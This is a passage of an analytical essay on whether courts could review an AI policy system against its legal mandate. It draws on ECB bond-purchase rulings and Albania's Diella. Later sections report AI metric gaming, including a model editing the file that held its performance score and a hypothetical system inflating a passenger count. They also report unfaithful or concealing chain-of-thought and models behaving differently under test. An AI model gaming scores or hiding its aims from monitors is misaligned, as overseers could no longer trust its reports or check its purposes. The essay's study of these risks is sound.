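# Whether courts can hold a governing AI to its mandate when its actions have side effects everywhere

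## What it means to hold a policymaker to a mandate

Modern states leave many decisions to public bodies that voters do not elect, such as central banks, energy regulators and medicines agencies. The law that sets up each body gives it a task and lists the powers it may use, which together make up its mandate. Voters cannot remove the people in charge, so controlling these bodies is partly the job of the courts. People affected by a decision can, under certain conditions, ask judges whether the law allowed the body to make it.

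Central banks are hard to hold to a mandate because the interest rates they set to keep prices steady also affect house prices, government budgets and employment, which the law often leaves to others. European judges have had to decide whether a central bank oversteps its mandate when its actions have these effects. The same question would arise, probably more acutely, if a legislature gave an AI system a mandate to make public policy. Such a system might affect so much at once that its mandate no longer excluded anything, leaving judges with no limit to enforce.

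### Mandates and the courts

Scope review is a court's examination of whether an act lies within the mandate, not whether it is wise. For example, a city transport authority may have a legal power to set bus fares. If it doubles the fares and half the passengers stay away, the decision may be foolish, but it passes scope review because the authority has the power to set fares. If the authority bans cars from the city centre to fill its buses, it exceeds its mandate, because no law gave it power over cars. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers", and a court can annul it even if it is excellent policy.

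The doubled fares also lead some passengers to switch to cars, which adds traffic to roads that the highways department manages. Here, a side effect means an effect on a subject that the mandate leaves to someone else, whether or not anybody foresaw it. This is broader than the everyday sense because it includes intended effects. Few lawyers would think that some extra traffic makes a fare rise ultra vires. If fares rose tenfold, so that the buses ran empty and the ring road jammed every morning, it would be less obvious whether the rise was ultra vires.

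A court can settle a case like that only if it is justiciable, meaning that judges have a standard they can apply to decide it. Some disputes about legal limits fail this condition. The best-known recent example is *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about electoral districts. Republican legislators in North Carolina had told their mapmaker to use political data to draw a map that would send ten Republicans and three Democrats to Congress. The Court called the plans before it "highly partisan, by any measure" but declined to rule on them, because it had tried for decades without success to find "judicially manageable standards" for such claims. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of the nine justices, held that federal judges had "no legal standards to limit and direct their decisions" (quoted in Charles and Fuentes-Rohwer, *Dirty Thinking About Law and Democracy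 in Rucho v. Common Cause*).

The challengers lost because the majority found no legal standard to apply, not because of the facts. American law tolerates some party advantage in the drawing of districts, so a judge would have had to decide how much was too much, and the majority found no answer in the Constitution. The four dissenters thought the lower courts had already worked out a usable standard, so judges disagree even about what they can manage. European courts seldom turn a case away on these grounds. They are more likely to hear it and then defer, overturning an expert body's assessment only for manifest error, meaning that it is plainly wrong.

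### The European Central Bank's mandate

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its mandate comes from the EU treaties, which assign monetary policy for the euro area exclusively to the EU and leave economic policy, including taxes and public spending, to the member states. To protect this division, the treaties bar the ECB from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them, and bar the EU and its member states from taking over another state's debts.

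The ECB's primary objective is price stability. It must also support the general economic policies of the EU, but only "without prejudice" to that objective, so price stability comes first where the two conflict. The treaties give no figure for price stability, and the ECB chose its current target of 2 per cent inflation. The treaties also do not define "monetary policy". They state its objective and refer to "the definition and conduct" of a single monetary policy without setting its limits.

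The Cambridge University Press chapter *The Monetary Policy of the European Central Bank* compares the ECB to Humpty Dumpty, the Lewis Carroll character who makes words mean whatever he chooses. The comparison goes a little too far, because the EU Court of Justice has examined for itself, in two cases about bond purchases, whether the ECB's programmes counted as monetary policy. But the chapter also explains why such cases keep arising. The treaty text clearly separates monetary policy from economic policy, although the two are not clearly separate in the economy itself.

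### How an interest-rate rise reaches prices

Suppose the ECB raises its deposit rate, the interest it pays commercial banks on money they leave with it overnight, from 2 to 2.5 per cent. A bank that can earn 2.5 per cent without risk has little reason to lend to another bank for less, so short-term market rates rise by about half a percentage point almost at once. Banks then pay more for part of their funding and pass much of the increase on to customers. A household with a variable-rate mortgage of €200,000 owes roughly €1,000 more in interest each year. A firm that was about to borrow for a new warehouse decides to wait. Savers earn a little more on the money they keep in the bank.

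Households and firms therefore spend less. Shops and builders have fewer customers, and businesses with unsold stock or idle crews are slower to raise prices and wages. Inflation falls, usually after a year or more. Higher rates also lower inflation by drawing foreign money into the euro, which strengthens the currency and makes imports cheaper (and exports harder to sell). Firms that expect the ECB to control inflation may also raise prices less before spending has fallen, but that expectation depends on the bank being ready to squeeze spending if it has to.

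By the time prices respond, the rate rise has affected much that the treaties leave to the member states. Unemployment is somewhat higher than it would have been, and builders start fewer homes. A government that refinances €100 billion of debt at the higher rate pays half a billion euros more a year, and must raise taxes, cut spending or borrow to cover it. Money has moved from borrowers to savers. A more careful central bank could not avoid most of these effects, because a rate rise lowers inflation largely by changing how much people borrow, build and hire.

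### What an AI policy system would be

An AI policy system is an AI system that chooses and carries out public policy under a mandate, without a human deciding each measure. If an AI model forecasts inflation and a committee of central bankers then votes on the interest rate, the committee chooses the policy, so the model is not an AI policy system. If a law ties the rate to a formula, so that each extra point of inflation adds a set amount, a computer can carry out the policy unaided, but the people who wrote the formula chose the policy, and a court can review the formula just once. An AI policy system would be given an objective, such as inflation near 2 per cent, and a set of instruments, and would itself work out which to use, when and how strongly.

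The boundary is blurred in practice, since an official who approves two hundred machine recommendations a day without reading them is only formally deciding them. The distinction still matters for scope review, because a judge can look at a committee's minutes and reasons to learn why it acted, or read a formula to learn what it does. A judge can't straightforwardly do either with a system that picks its own measures.

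No government appears to run such a system today. Most of the AI in public administration informs an official or applies criteria that people have set. For example, French tax offices use image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools. Idaho's health department used an algorithmic tool to set care budgets for disabled people, and a federal court found that the tool violated their right to due process. The court based that ruling on fair procedure, not on whether the department had acted in another body's area of responsibility.

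Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but the system's legal powers are much smaller than the title suggests. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the system, called Diella, as a member of his cabinet, and the Albanian Government's website lists it as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Diella was previously the virtual assistant of e-Albania, the state's online portal, where some 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president left Diella off the list of sixteen ministers and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

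Thirty-nine opposition deputies challenged that arrangement. Albania's Constitutional Court rejected their case on 8 October 2026 and released its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a tool for processing public procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court added that an AI system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that responsibility for what an authority does through AI stays with the body or official the law gave the power to. The court did not rule on the merits because it held that the decrees were not general rules open to its review and that the deputies lacked standing to bring a dispute between institutions. Two judges dissented. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”,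 Kushtetuesja* (2026), they wanted a ruling on the merits and held that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

There is also no evidence that Diella decides tenders, the job for which Rama promoted it. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) relays a September 2026 interview in which the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still "in development", with the technical specifications barely finished. In November Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that the process would be "manually auditable" (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). So Diella has a minister's title but, as far as outsiders can tell, no minister's power. The judgment settles who answers under Albanian law for an act that an official performs through AI. It does not settle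 how a judge would tell whether the act lay within the official's mandate.

### The argument that scope review would fail

The worry about AI policy systems can now take the form of an argument.

1. Scope review restrains a body only if some acts that would be useful to it fall outside its mandate, by a standard that judges can apply.
2. A capable AI policy system affects nearly every subject, so nearly every effective act it takes has side effects.
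3. If side effects take an act outside the mandate, nearly every effective act of the system is unlawful.
4. If side effects do not take an act outside the mandate, nearly every act of the system is lawful.
5. Either way, scope review puts nearly all the system's useful acts on the same side of the line. It separates nothing, and so it cannot hold the system to a mandate while letting it work.

A limit constrains a body only if it forbids something useful to that body, as banning cars would be to the transport authority. A law that forbids a central bank to issue driving licences does not constrain the bank, because issuing them would not help it control prices.

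The third step describes a standard so strict that it condemns every effective act, which amounts to a ban on the system. Under this standard, no ECB rate rise of any size would be lawful. A legislature that set up such a system presumably wanted it to do something, and a court would be reluctant to read the law in a way that defeats its purpose. Judges would therefore feel considerable pressure to adopt the opposite reading, under which side effects never matter and almost every action is lawful.

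The argument depends mostly on the claim about the system's reach, which is a prediction. No court has ruled on it, and nobody can measure the reach of a system that does not exist. The interest-rate example supports the claim for one institution with one main instrument. The claim is plausible for any mandate with an economy-wide objective, such as stable prices or lower emissions, because so many other things affect those objectives. It is much weaker for a system that times traffic lights. On the other hand, a system that predicts consequences well could use that skill to find measures with fewer side effects, though it would do so only if its objective or the law gave it a reason to.

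The argument also assumes that side effects determine whether an act is lawful, and that they do so in an all-or-nothing way. Someone who accepts the claim about reach can still reject the conclusion by denying either assumption.

A court could avoid the problem of side effects by using a test that does not depend on them. It could ask which objective an act pursues (the purpose test), as the EU Court of Justice did with the ECB's bond purchases, or whether the mandate grants the instrument that the act uses (the permitted-means test).

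The other is a standard of degree, which tolerates some side effects and forbids others. A judge could ask whether the side effects are out of proportion to the objective (the weighing test), as the German Constitutional Court demanded in 2020, or could count only an act's direct effects (the direct-effect test). AI researchers have proposed a related approach that needs no judge at the moment of decision. They would add an impact penalty to the system's own objective, which lowers the system's score when it makes large changes to its surroundings.

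## Judging by purpose, as the EU Court of Justice did with bond purchases

A judge who applies the purpose test asks what an act is meant to achieve and assigns it to the policy field that aim belongs to. If the transport authority raises fares to pay for new buses, the rise is transport policy, even if it puts many more cars on the ring road. The test suits central banks because their measures affect the whole economy but usually have one declared aim. The EU Court of Justice developed the test in three judgments between 2012 and 2018, on measures that governments and the ECB took during the euro area's debt crisis and the years of low inflation that followed.

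### A rescue fund run by governments

The first case concerned governments rather than the central bank. In 2011 EU leaders agreed to amend the treaties so that euro countries could set up the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a permanent fund that would lend to members in financial trouble on strict conditions. Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged the plan in the Irish courts, which asked the EU Court, among other things, whether the amendment let governments make monetary policy, a power the treaties reserve to the EU.

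In *Pringle v Ireland* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the fund was economic rather than monetary policy and that the governments could go ahead with it. The treaty provisions on monetary policy refer to its objectives rather than its instruments (paragraph 53), but the Court examined both the fund's objective and its instruments (paragraph 55). The objective was to safeguard the stability of the euro area as a whole, which the judges found "clearly distinct" from price stability (paragraph 56). The instrument was financial assistance to a state, which they considered plainly not monetary (paragraph 57).

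A fund that keeps Greece or Ireland solvent also steadies the currency they use, so the governments' measure would have effects in the ECB's field. The Court ruled for the governments in 2012, saying that an economic measure does not become a monetary one "for the sole reason that it may have indirect effects" on the euro's stability. Three years later it applied the same reasoning in the ECB's favour, holding that a monetary measure does not become an economic one merely because of its indirect effects.

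### An offer to buy bonds without a fixed limit

By the summer of 2012 Spain and Italy were paying far more to borrow than Germany. The ECB believed this was partly because investors feared the euro would break up. In July Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, said the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". On 6 September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), an offer to buy the bonds of governments in trouble from the investors who held them. Paragraph 4 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) reproduces the terms. A government qualified only if it had a programme with the ESM, the euro area's rescue fund, or its predecessor, and kept to the conditions. The ECB would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run, and it set no advance limit on its purchases.

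It never bought any. The announcement alone brought borrowing costs down, and Feld, Fuest and colleagues, in *Dismantling the Boundaries of the ECB's Monetary Policy Mandate* (2016), cite an estimate that it cut the yield on two-year Spanish and Italian bonds by two percentage points. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it falls when the price rises.)

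Several groups of Germans, one with more than 11,000 signatories, challenged the offer in the German Federal Constitutional Court. They argued that the ECB's real aim was to save the euro, and that this was a job for governments. The court was inclined to agree, and in January 2014 it referred a case to the EU Court for the first time.

The EU Court disagreed with them, holding in paragraph 46 of *Gauweiler* that a judge deciding whether a measure is monetary policy should look "principally to the objectives of that measure", with the instruments also relevant. It took the objective from the ECB's press release, which said that OMT was meant to safeguard the transmission of monetary policy and its "singleness". Transmission is the process by which the ECB's interest rate affects prices. If fear of a euro break-up keeps Spanish banks' funding costs high, a rate cut makes borrowing cheaper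 for a builder in Munich but not for one in Seville, and the ECB cannot steer prices across the whole currency area. A measure that repairs transmission therefore serves price stability (paragraph 50).

The instrument was easier to classify, because the ECB's statute allows it to buy and sell securities in the financial markets, and bonds are securities (paragraph 54). Since its objective and instrument were both monetary, OMT was monetary policy. It might also help to hold the euro area together, and its conditions might push governments towards economic reforms, but these indirect effects did not change the classification (paragraphs 52 and 59).

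The ESM can also buy government bonds from investors on condition that the government carries out reforms, and such a purchase may count as economic policy. In paragraphs 63 and 64, the Court held that the same kind of purchase by the ECB was monetary policy, because the two institutions had different objectives and the difference was "decisive". So if the ESM bought €1 billion of Spanish bonds on Monday and the ECB bought another billion on Tuesday, the first purchase could be economic policy and the second monetary policy, although their effects on the Spanish treasury would be almost the same.

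### Purchases on a very large scale

Under its next programme, the ECB actually spent money. In early 2015 euro-area inflation was well below the bank's aim at the time, which was below but close to 2 per cent, and the bank had already cut interest rates about as far as it thought it could. In March it adopted the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which it and the national central banks would buy government bonds from investors. Such purchases push bond prices up and yields down, and they leave the sellers with cash to lend or invest elsewhere. Borrowing becomes cheaper, and inflation then responds much as it would to a cut in interest rates.

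The ECB planned to make €60 billion of purchases a month under the PSPP and two smaller programmes, according to its decision as quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018). The Court's press release, *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), puts the volume of the PSPP at €1,534.8 billion on 12 May 2017. By June 2021 it had reached €2.55 trillion. Unlike OMT, the PSPP covered nearly all the euro countries, roughly in proportion to their shares in the ECB's capital, and required no reforms in return.

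Heinrich Weiss and other German claimants argued that bond purchases on this scale were economic policy because they predictably eased government budgets. The German Constitutional Court made the same argument when it referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in 2017. It suggested that if an effect was "foreseeable with certainty", the ECB must have intended it or knowingly accepted it, and that calling such an effect indirect made little sense.

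The EU Court of Justice readily accepted the purpose of the ECB's bond-buying programme, the PSPP, because the ECB had adopted it to bring inflation back towards 2 per cent (the classification begins at paragraph 53 of the judgment). The decisive issue was whether the ECB could adopt measures whose economic effects it foresaw. The Court said that a central bank that wants to move inflation "necessarily has to adopt measures that have certain effects on the real economy", even though governments might seek the same effects for their own purposes. It reasoned that barring the ECB from any measure whose economic effects it foresaw and accepted would prevent it from using the means that the treaties give it, and could make its task impossible in a crisis with a risk of falling prices. The Court therefore held that the PSPP stayed within the ECB's mandate.

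### The argument from necessity

In *Weiss*, the Court reasoned that foreseen economic effects do not by themselves take a measure outside monetary policy. If they did, the treaties would have given the bank a task and forbidden it to carry that task out, which the states that signed them can hardly have intended.

This reply to the claim about foresight seems right. A central bank with good economists foresees more of its side effects than one with bad economists. If foreseeing a side effect counted against a measure, the bank with bad economists would have wider powers, and the other would have a reason to stop studying how its measures affect rents or pensions.

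The argument proves less than it may appear to, though. The Court rejected a rule that would bar the ECB "altogether" from measures with foreseeable economic effects. Some overlap is unavoidable, but that doesn't make any amount of it lawful, just as a transport authority's need to put some passengers off the buses would not excuse a tenfold fare rise. The German judges wanted the ECB's economic side effects weighed against its monetary aim, which is a less strict rule than the complete bar that the Court's best argument defeats.

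Judging by purpose also assumes that the legislature validly gave the body its task. This is hardly in doubt for the ECB, because the member states ratified the treaties that gave it the task of price stability. The same treaties leave economic policy to the states, but a judge who let that provision cancel the ECB's task would be favouring one part of the treaties over another of equal rank.

The most important assumption is that the body cannot do its task with less overlap. A transport authority that could fill its buses by running them on time would have a poor case for closing a road. In *Weiss* the ECB had a fairly good case that its bond purchases were necessary. Its interest rates were at their lower bound, and it had spent months buying private assets without raising inflation enough. The programme also limited how much of each bond issue the central banks could buy. The Court of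 Justice of the European Union saw no sign that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well or as fast.

But the court reviewed that question only for manifest error, and much of the evidence was the ECB's own economic analysis. The ruling therefore shows that the ECB's claim of necessity was plausible, without independently confirming it. To win, the claimants would have needed an alternative so clearly better that the ECB was plainly wrong not to choose it. Outsiders seldom have the data or models to produce one.

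### Who gets to state the purpose

The main objection to the purpose test is that a body can set its own limits by naming its own purpose. After *Weiss* went back to Germany, the Constitutional Court complained in 2020 that the EU Court had accepted the ECB's "proclaimed objectives" as fact "without further scrutiny". It held that this approach would let the ECB decide how far its own powers reached and use a monetary aim to disguise an economic programme.

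Feld and colleagues had made the same objection to the OMT judgment four years earlier. They wrote as the Kronberger Kreis, the scientific council of a German free-market foundation, and found it remarkable that the Court had relied on the ECB's press release alone to establish OMT's purpose. With that approach, whether a measure is lawful depends largely on how the institution that designed it chooses to describe it.

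The purpose test makes the legal result depend on which description of an action the judge starts from. The official description of OMT, for example, changed within weeks. In July 2012 Draghi spoke of preserving the euro, but by September the ECB's press release gave the aim as protecting the transmission and singleness of monetary policy. A judge who had started from the speech might well have reached the opposite result, because the Court had already held in *Pringle* that safeguarding the euro area as a whole was an aim of economic policy. The two statements may both have been sincere, since a break-up of the euro would have ended the ECB's ability to keep prices stable in it, and a person can describe the same rescue by what is at stake or by how it works.

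The Kronberger Kreis also objected that the stated purpose could cover too much. An ECB rate cut never works equally well everywhere, because countries have different industries, labour laws and banks. Nearly any gap in borrowing costs could therefore be called a "disruption" that the ECB may repair. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had argued that the high yields of 2012 reflected reasonable doubts about whether some governments would control their budgets. If so, those governments were meant to feel the pressure under the treaties. The ECB thought that a good part of the gap came from unjustified fear. The Court relied on the ECB for both the purpose and the finding of fact that made it relevant. It held in paragraphs 74 and 75 of *Gauweiler* that the ECB's analysis contained no manifest error, and that disagreement among experts did not change this.

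The judges worked through the causal link from bond yields to price stability themselves, so the objection goes too far if it means that they accepted whatever the ECB wrote. They also checked that the ECB's statute listed the instrument, and held that the bank must examine the situation carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. The ECB would probably have lost if it had announced that it was buying bonds to spare Spain a default, but a bank with competent lawyers will not announce that. The Court did not find in any of these three cases that anyone had exceeded their powers. That could be because the ECB and the governments stayed within them, or because a carefully worded purpose nearly always passes, and three cases are too few to tell which.

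One remedy is to infer the purpose from the design of the measure, as the German judges had tried to do in 2014. Under OMT, the ECB would buy the bonds of selected countries only, if they met the conditions of a rescue programme, and this would immediately narrow the gap between those countries' yields and everyone else's. The judges inferred that the ECB wanted to keep the weaker countries in the euro. Courts often infer aims this way, as when a judge concludes from the height of a wall that its owner meant to block a neighbour's view. The inference is harder with a central bank, because every effective monetary measure also does something that a finance minister might want. The judge has to distinguish the effects that reveal the bank's purpose from the side effects.

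### Looking at how the measure works

*Consistency and Coherence in Adjudicating the ECB's Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük, 2021) argues that the Court already had the means to draw that distinction, and that the German complaint overlooks the word "indirect". The Court held that indirect economic effects do not change the nature of a monetary measure, which implies that direct ones can. If so, the ECB cannot establish that a measure is monetary just by stating a suitable purpose.

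They admit that the Court's own use of "indirect" is confusing. When a commercial bank sells a bond to the ECB, it has cash where it used to have a bond. That is about as direct an effect as a purchase can have, yet in *Weiss* the Court discussed it as an example of an indirect one. The effect on inflation, which makes the programme monetary policy, comes only at the end of a long chain of events. The Court's wording could be defended by counting every effect on something other than price stability or the singleness of monetary policy as indirect, but the word would then add nothing. Since many tax and spending measures also affect prices a little, a judge would have no objective way to tell monetary policy from economic policy.

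Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük prefer to ask whether an effect is "a necessary part of the transmission of a monetary policy decision". A direct effect that forms part of the chain from interest rates to prices belongs to monetary policy, even if it is economic in the everyday sense. The PSPP's effects on banks' balance sheets therefore fall within monetary policy. They treat the savings for government budgets as an indirect economic effect, which does not change the classification. But a measure whose direct effect lies outside the chain is economic policy, whatever its author has declared.

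On this reading the PSPP passes and OMT fails. The PSPP acts directly on the chain, because the purchases lower banks' funding costs and banks can pass the saving on to customers. The direct effect of OMT was to end a liquidity crisis that threatened to make governments and banks insolvent. This is much like the ESM's lending to governments, which the Court had called economic policy in *Pringle*. OMT did restore the chain, but only as a consequence of the rescue. The paper concludes that the Court decided *Gauweiler* and *Weiss* inconsistently. This is a proposal, and the law remains that both programmes were valid.

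Their reading improves on relying on press releases, because an outsider can investigate how a measure works without knowing what the ECB's Governing Council was thinking. But it may not separate the two programmes as neatly as they suggest. In paragraph 78 of *Gauweiler* the Court treated it as common ground that a government's bond yields play "a decisive role" in what other borrowers in the country pay. If so, OMT also acted on a link in the chain when it lowered Spanish yields, and the relief for the Spanish treasury followed from that. The PSPP could hardly have worked without lowering government bond yields, so the savings for finance ministers were more central to the programme than the label "indirect" suggests.

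A court that adopted the reading would therefore need an agreed account of how monetary policy affects prices, detailed enough to show which effects come first. Economists have a reasonably good account for interest rates and a less settled one for large bond purchases. For an announcement that calmed a panic without any purchases, they would have to rely largely on judgement.

### What necessity would excuse in an AI policy system

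If a legislature gave an AI policy system the ECB's task of keeping inflation near 2 per cent, the argument from necessity would apply with little change. This sets aside for now whether such a system has a purpose that a court could examine. The system could not move inflation without affecting jobs, rents and government budgets. It might forecast those effects in more detail than any committee does, and a court that held good forecasts against it would again be rewarding ignorance of side effects.

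The argument's two assumptions would need to be re-examined for an AI policy system. A treaty sets the ECB's task, while an ordinary statute would probably set the AI system's. A court might then hold that the legislature had no power to delegate so much, or might read the task narrowly so that other public bodies kept theirs. Necessity would also be harder to show if the system had many instruments. In 2015 the ECB could argue that it had no room left to cut interest rates. A system that could also adjust bank rules, consumption taxes and fuel reserves could seldom make a similar claim, and a judge could ask why it had not chosen the measure with the least overlap. If the court reviewed only for manifest error, though, it would rely mostly on the system's own forecasts for the answer.

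How broad the task is matters more than either of these. An authority that sets bus fares cannot avoid causing some extra traffic, and the argument from necessity justifies that traffic and very little else. An authority that must keep prices stable cannot avoid affecting employment, house prices and public debt, and in *Weiss* the argument justified all of these effects. An AI given the task of raising the country's standard of living could not do so without affecting wages, schools, hospitals and housing, so the same argument would justify overlap with every ministry responsible for them.

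The reading that Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük propose would help little with such a task. Price stability has a recognised chain of causes, and some effects lie outside it, but nearly everything a government does affects living standards. If the system rewrote the school curriculum because better-educated workers earn more, the purpose would be genuine and the effect on wages would be a necessary step towards it. A judge who followed *Weiss* would have no reason to call the new curriculum ultra vires, even if another law left schools to the education ministry.

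## Whether an AI system has a purpose that a court can examine

Suppose an AI system rewrote the school curriculum, and its stated reason was to raise wages. A judge applying the purpose test would want to know whether that was the real reason or whether the system had, for example, dropped music lessons to save money. Lawyers know where to look for evidence of a ministry's or a central bank's purpose, but it is much less clear which documents or data would count as evidence of an AI system's purpose.

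### Where judges look for an institution's purpose

Formal EU decisions usually open with recitals, which explain why the body acted. The recitals to the ECB's PSPP decision gave higher inflation as the aim, while for OMT the judges had only a press release. Minutes may record an argument that the recitals leave out. A body may also have to give reasons to the people it affects. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, recalls in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that Britain's highest court once required a home secretary who set a prisoner's minimum term to show "how his mind is working". Judges can also infer a purpose from what the measure does, as the German judges did with OMT.

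These sources are useful partly because they can contradict each other. If the recitals of a fare rise mention only bus revenue, but the minutes are all about traffic on the ring road, a judge has grounds for suspicion. English courts are also reluctant to accept reasons that an official first gives after someone has sued, especially if no record from the time of the decision supports them, because even an honest official may reshape the story to fit the challenge.

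An AI policy system could supply something similar to each of these. It could write recitals for every measure, though they would deserve no more trust than a press release. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is a little like minutes. They can also explain a decision afterwards when asked. Judges could infer a purpose from the measure itself, as they do now. They would also have two kinds of evidence that no committee can provide. An expert can record the system's internal activity, and can give the same system the same decision again with one fact changed.

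### The argument from the objective function

Some lawyers expect an AI's purpose to be easier to find than a ministry's. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) came to this view in *Regulating by Robot* while answering an objection from American constitutional law. Congress may give an agency the power to make rules only if it also supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide that power, and the courts have accepted principles as loose as the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning cannot work without an objective function, a formula that scores possible outcomes and that the system tries to maximise. People have to write this formula. On their argument, courts that find "the public interest" clear enough must also accept a precise and measurable goal.

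In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr accept that machine learning often cannot show that a rule causes its intended benefit. They think an agency could still meet its duty to give reasons by showing that the rule optimises a well-built objective function, whose basic terms the public could obtain. They also think an algorithm lacks the self-interest that makes American courts wary of giving public power to private firms.

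This argument is strong for the systems it was mainly about, in which officials would list the possible rules and write the objective function, and the software would pick the rule with the highest score. Suppose the transport authority gives such a program forty fare tables and asks for the one that raises the most revenue without losing more than 5 per cent of passengers. A judge can read the goal and every option, which is more than most statutes or press releases offer.

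But an objective function describes the aim of the whole system, while a court reviewing scope examines one measure at a time. If the function settles the purpose, every measure has the same purpose. A system with an inflation target would be pursuing price stability both when it changed interest rates and when it changed the school curriculum, and both measures would pass the purpose test. This is not a flaw in Coglianese and Lehr's argument, because they were asking whether Congress may hand over power at all. Still, a clearer goal makes the purpose test easier to apply without making it better at catching a measure with a pretext. To catch one, a judge needs evidence about why the system chose that particular measure.

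### One written objective and several aims

The argument also assumes that the system pursues the objective people wrote down. This is less certain for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and a legislature would probably base an AI policy system on one today.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then train it on tasks, adjusting it to give answers that score well with human raters, automatic tests or another model that imitates the raters. None of this training has to mention fares or inflation. The operator later adds an instruction in ordinary language, such as "keep inflation near 2 per cent". How the model carries out that instruction depends on tendencies it acquired in training, which nobody wrote down. The training objective, the instruction and the goal the model acts on may therefore be three different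 things. A court that asks for "the objective function" might receive only the formula used to train the model to predict words.

Even a precise instruction can fit several aims. Suppose the transport authority tells a system to increase the number of journeys that its ticket readers record, and the system halves off-peak fares. It may be trying to get more people onto buses, which is the authority's job. It may instead be trying to take cars off the ring road, which is the highways department's job, or simply to raise the count. The fare cut serves all three aims equally well. A few months later the system splits a cross-town route in two, so that anyone travelling the whole way has to change buses. Of the route's 4,000 daily passengers, 1,500 now touch in twice, and the recorded total rises to 5,500 although no more people are travelling. The count now looks like the real aim, but a judge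 who had reviewed only the fare cut could not have known that.

Something similar happened when Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score. The goal was measurable, as Coglianese and Lehr would want, and the edit did raise the score.

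### Reading the reasoning that a model writes

A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, has some advantages over minutes as a record of the reason for a measure. The model produces it at length at the time of the decision, and nobody edits it before publication. But it is evidence of purpose only if the model's decision depended on it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the written steps contribute causally to the answer, though they need not spell out every internal computation. It warns that a model could write plausible legal reasoning that masks a bias from its training data.

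Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's account of its reasoning is accurate. They ask the model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and an accurate account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason at length mentioned the hint less than 20 per cent of the time.

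Other results are better but vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of twelve models in which the rate of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. The paper also cites evidence that training which rewards only correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without making the answers worse. A government that chose its system on performance alone would not detect that loss.

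It is unclear how far these figures apply to public policy. A model can often answer a short test question without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may play no part in the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A decision about bond purchases would require extensive calculation, so the written calculations would probably be the ones the model used. But the model might not need to reason in writing to choose its aim, and could leave that aim out, even though a claimant alleging a disguised purpose would need evidence of it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that found this kind of omission, in which reasoning appears faithful but leaves out a key factor.

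The written reasoning of the newest models may also be less revealing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. The fuller technical report, quoted in The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings therefore do not show that Astra hides its aims in ordinary work. In a lawsuit, however, an operator who knew that judges would read the reasoning could instruct the system to make it look acceptable, and a model with more control over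 its text would be better at following that instruction.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried about Astra's design mainly because other companies might take it further and build models whose reasoning steps no human could read.

### Asking the same question again

A court can check the written reasons rather than take them on trust. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes one way to do this. The tester changes the factor in the input that the model called decisive and sees whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies.

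Rerunning an AI system on altered data could be very useful in a case like the one about OMT, the ECB's 2012 offer to buy the bonds of troubled governments. The ECB's real aim was in dispute, and the Governing Council could not forget the summer of 2012 and decide again on different facts. If an AI policy system had made the offer, an expert could give it the same data with the disruption to monetary transmission removed and the governments still in trouble. If the system still offered to buy their bonds, repairing transmission would look like a pretext. The expert could also run the reverse test, keeping the disruption but making the governments' finances healthy.

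The operator would have to keep the exact version of the model and all the data it had at the time. Because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next, the expert would need to run it many times. A more serious difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and there is now some evidence of this from a model's internal workings.

### Looking inside the model

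Anthropic's researchers developed a way to read part of what a model represents internally but does not write. A language model processes text in stages, as long lists of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calculates, for each word in a model's vocabulary, which pattern in those numbers makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. An investigator can then list the words whose patterns are strongest at any point in the processing.

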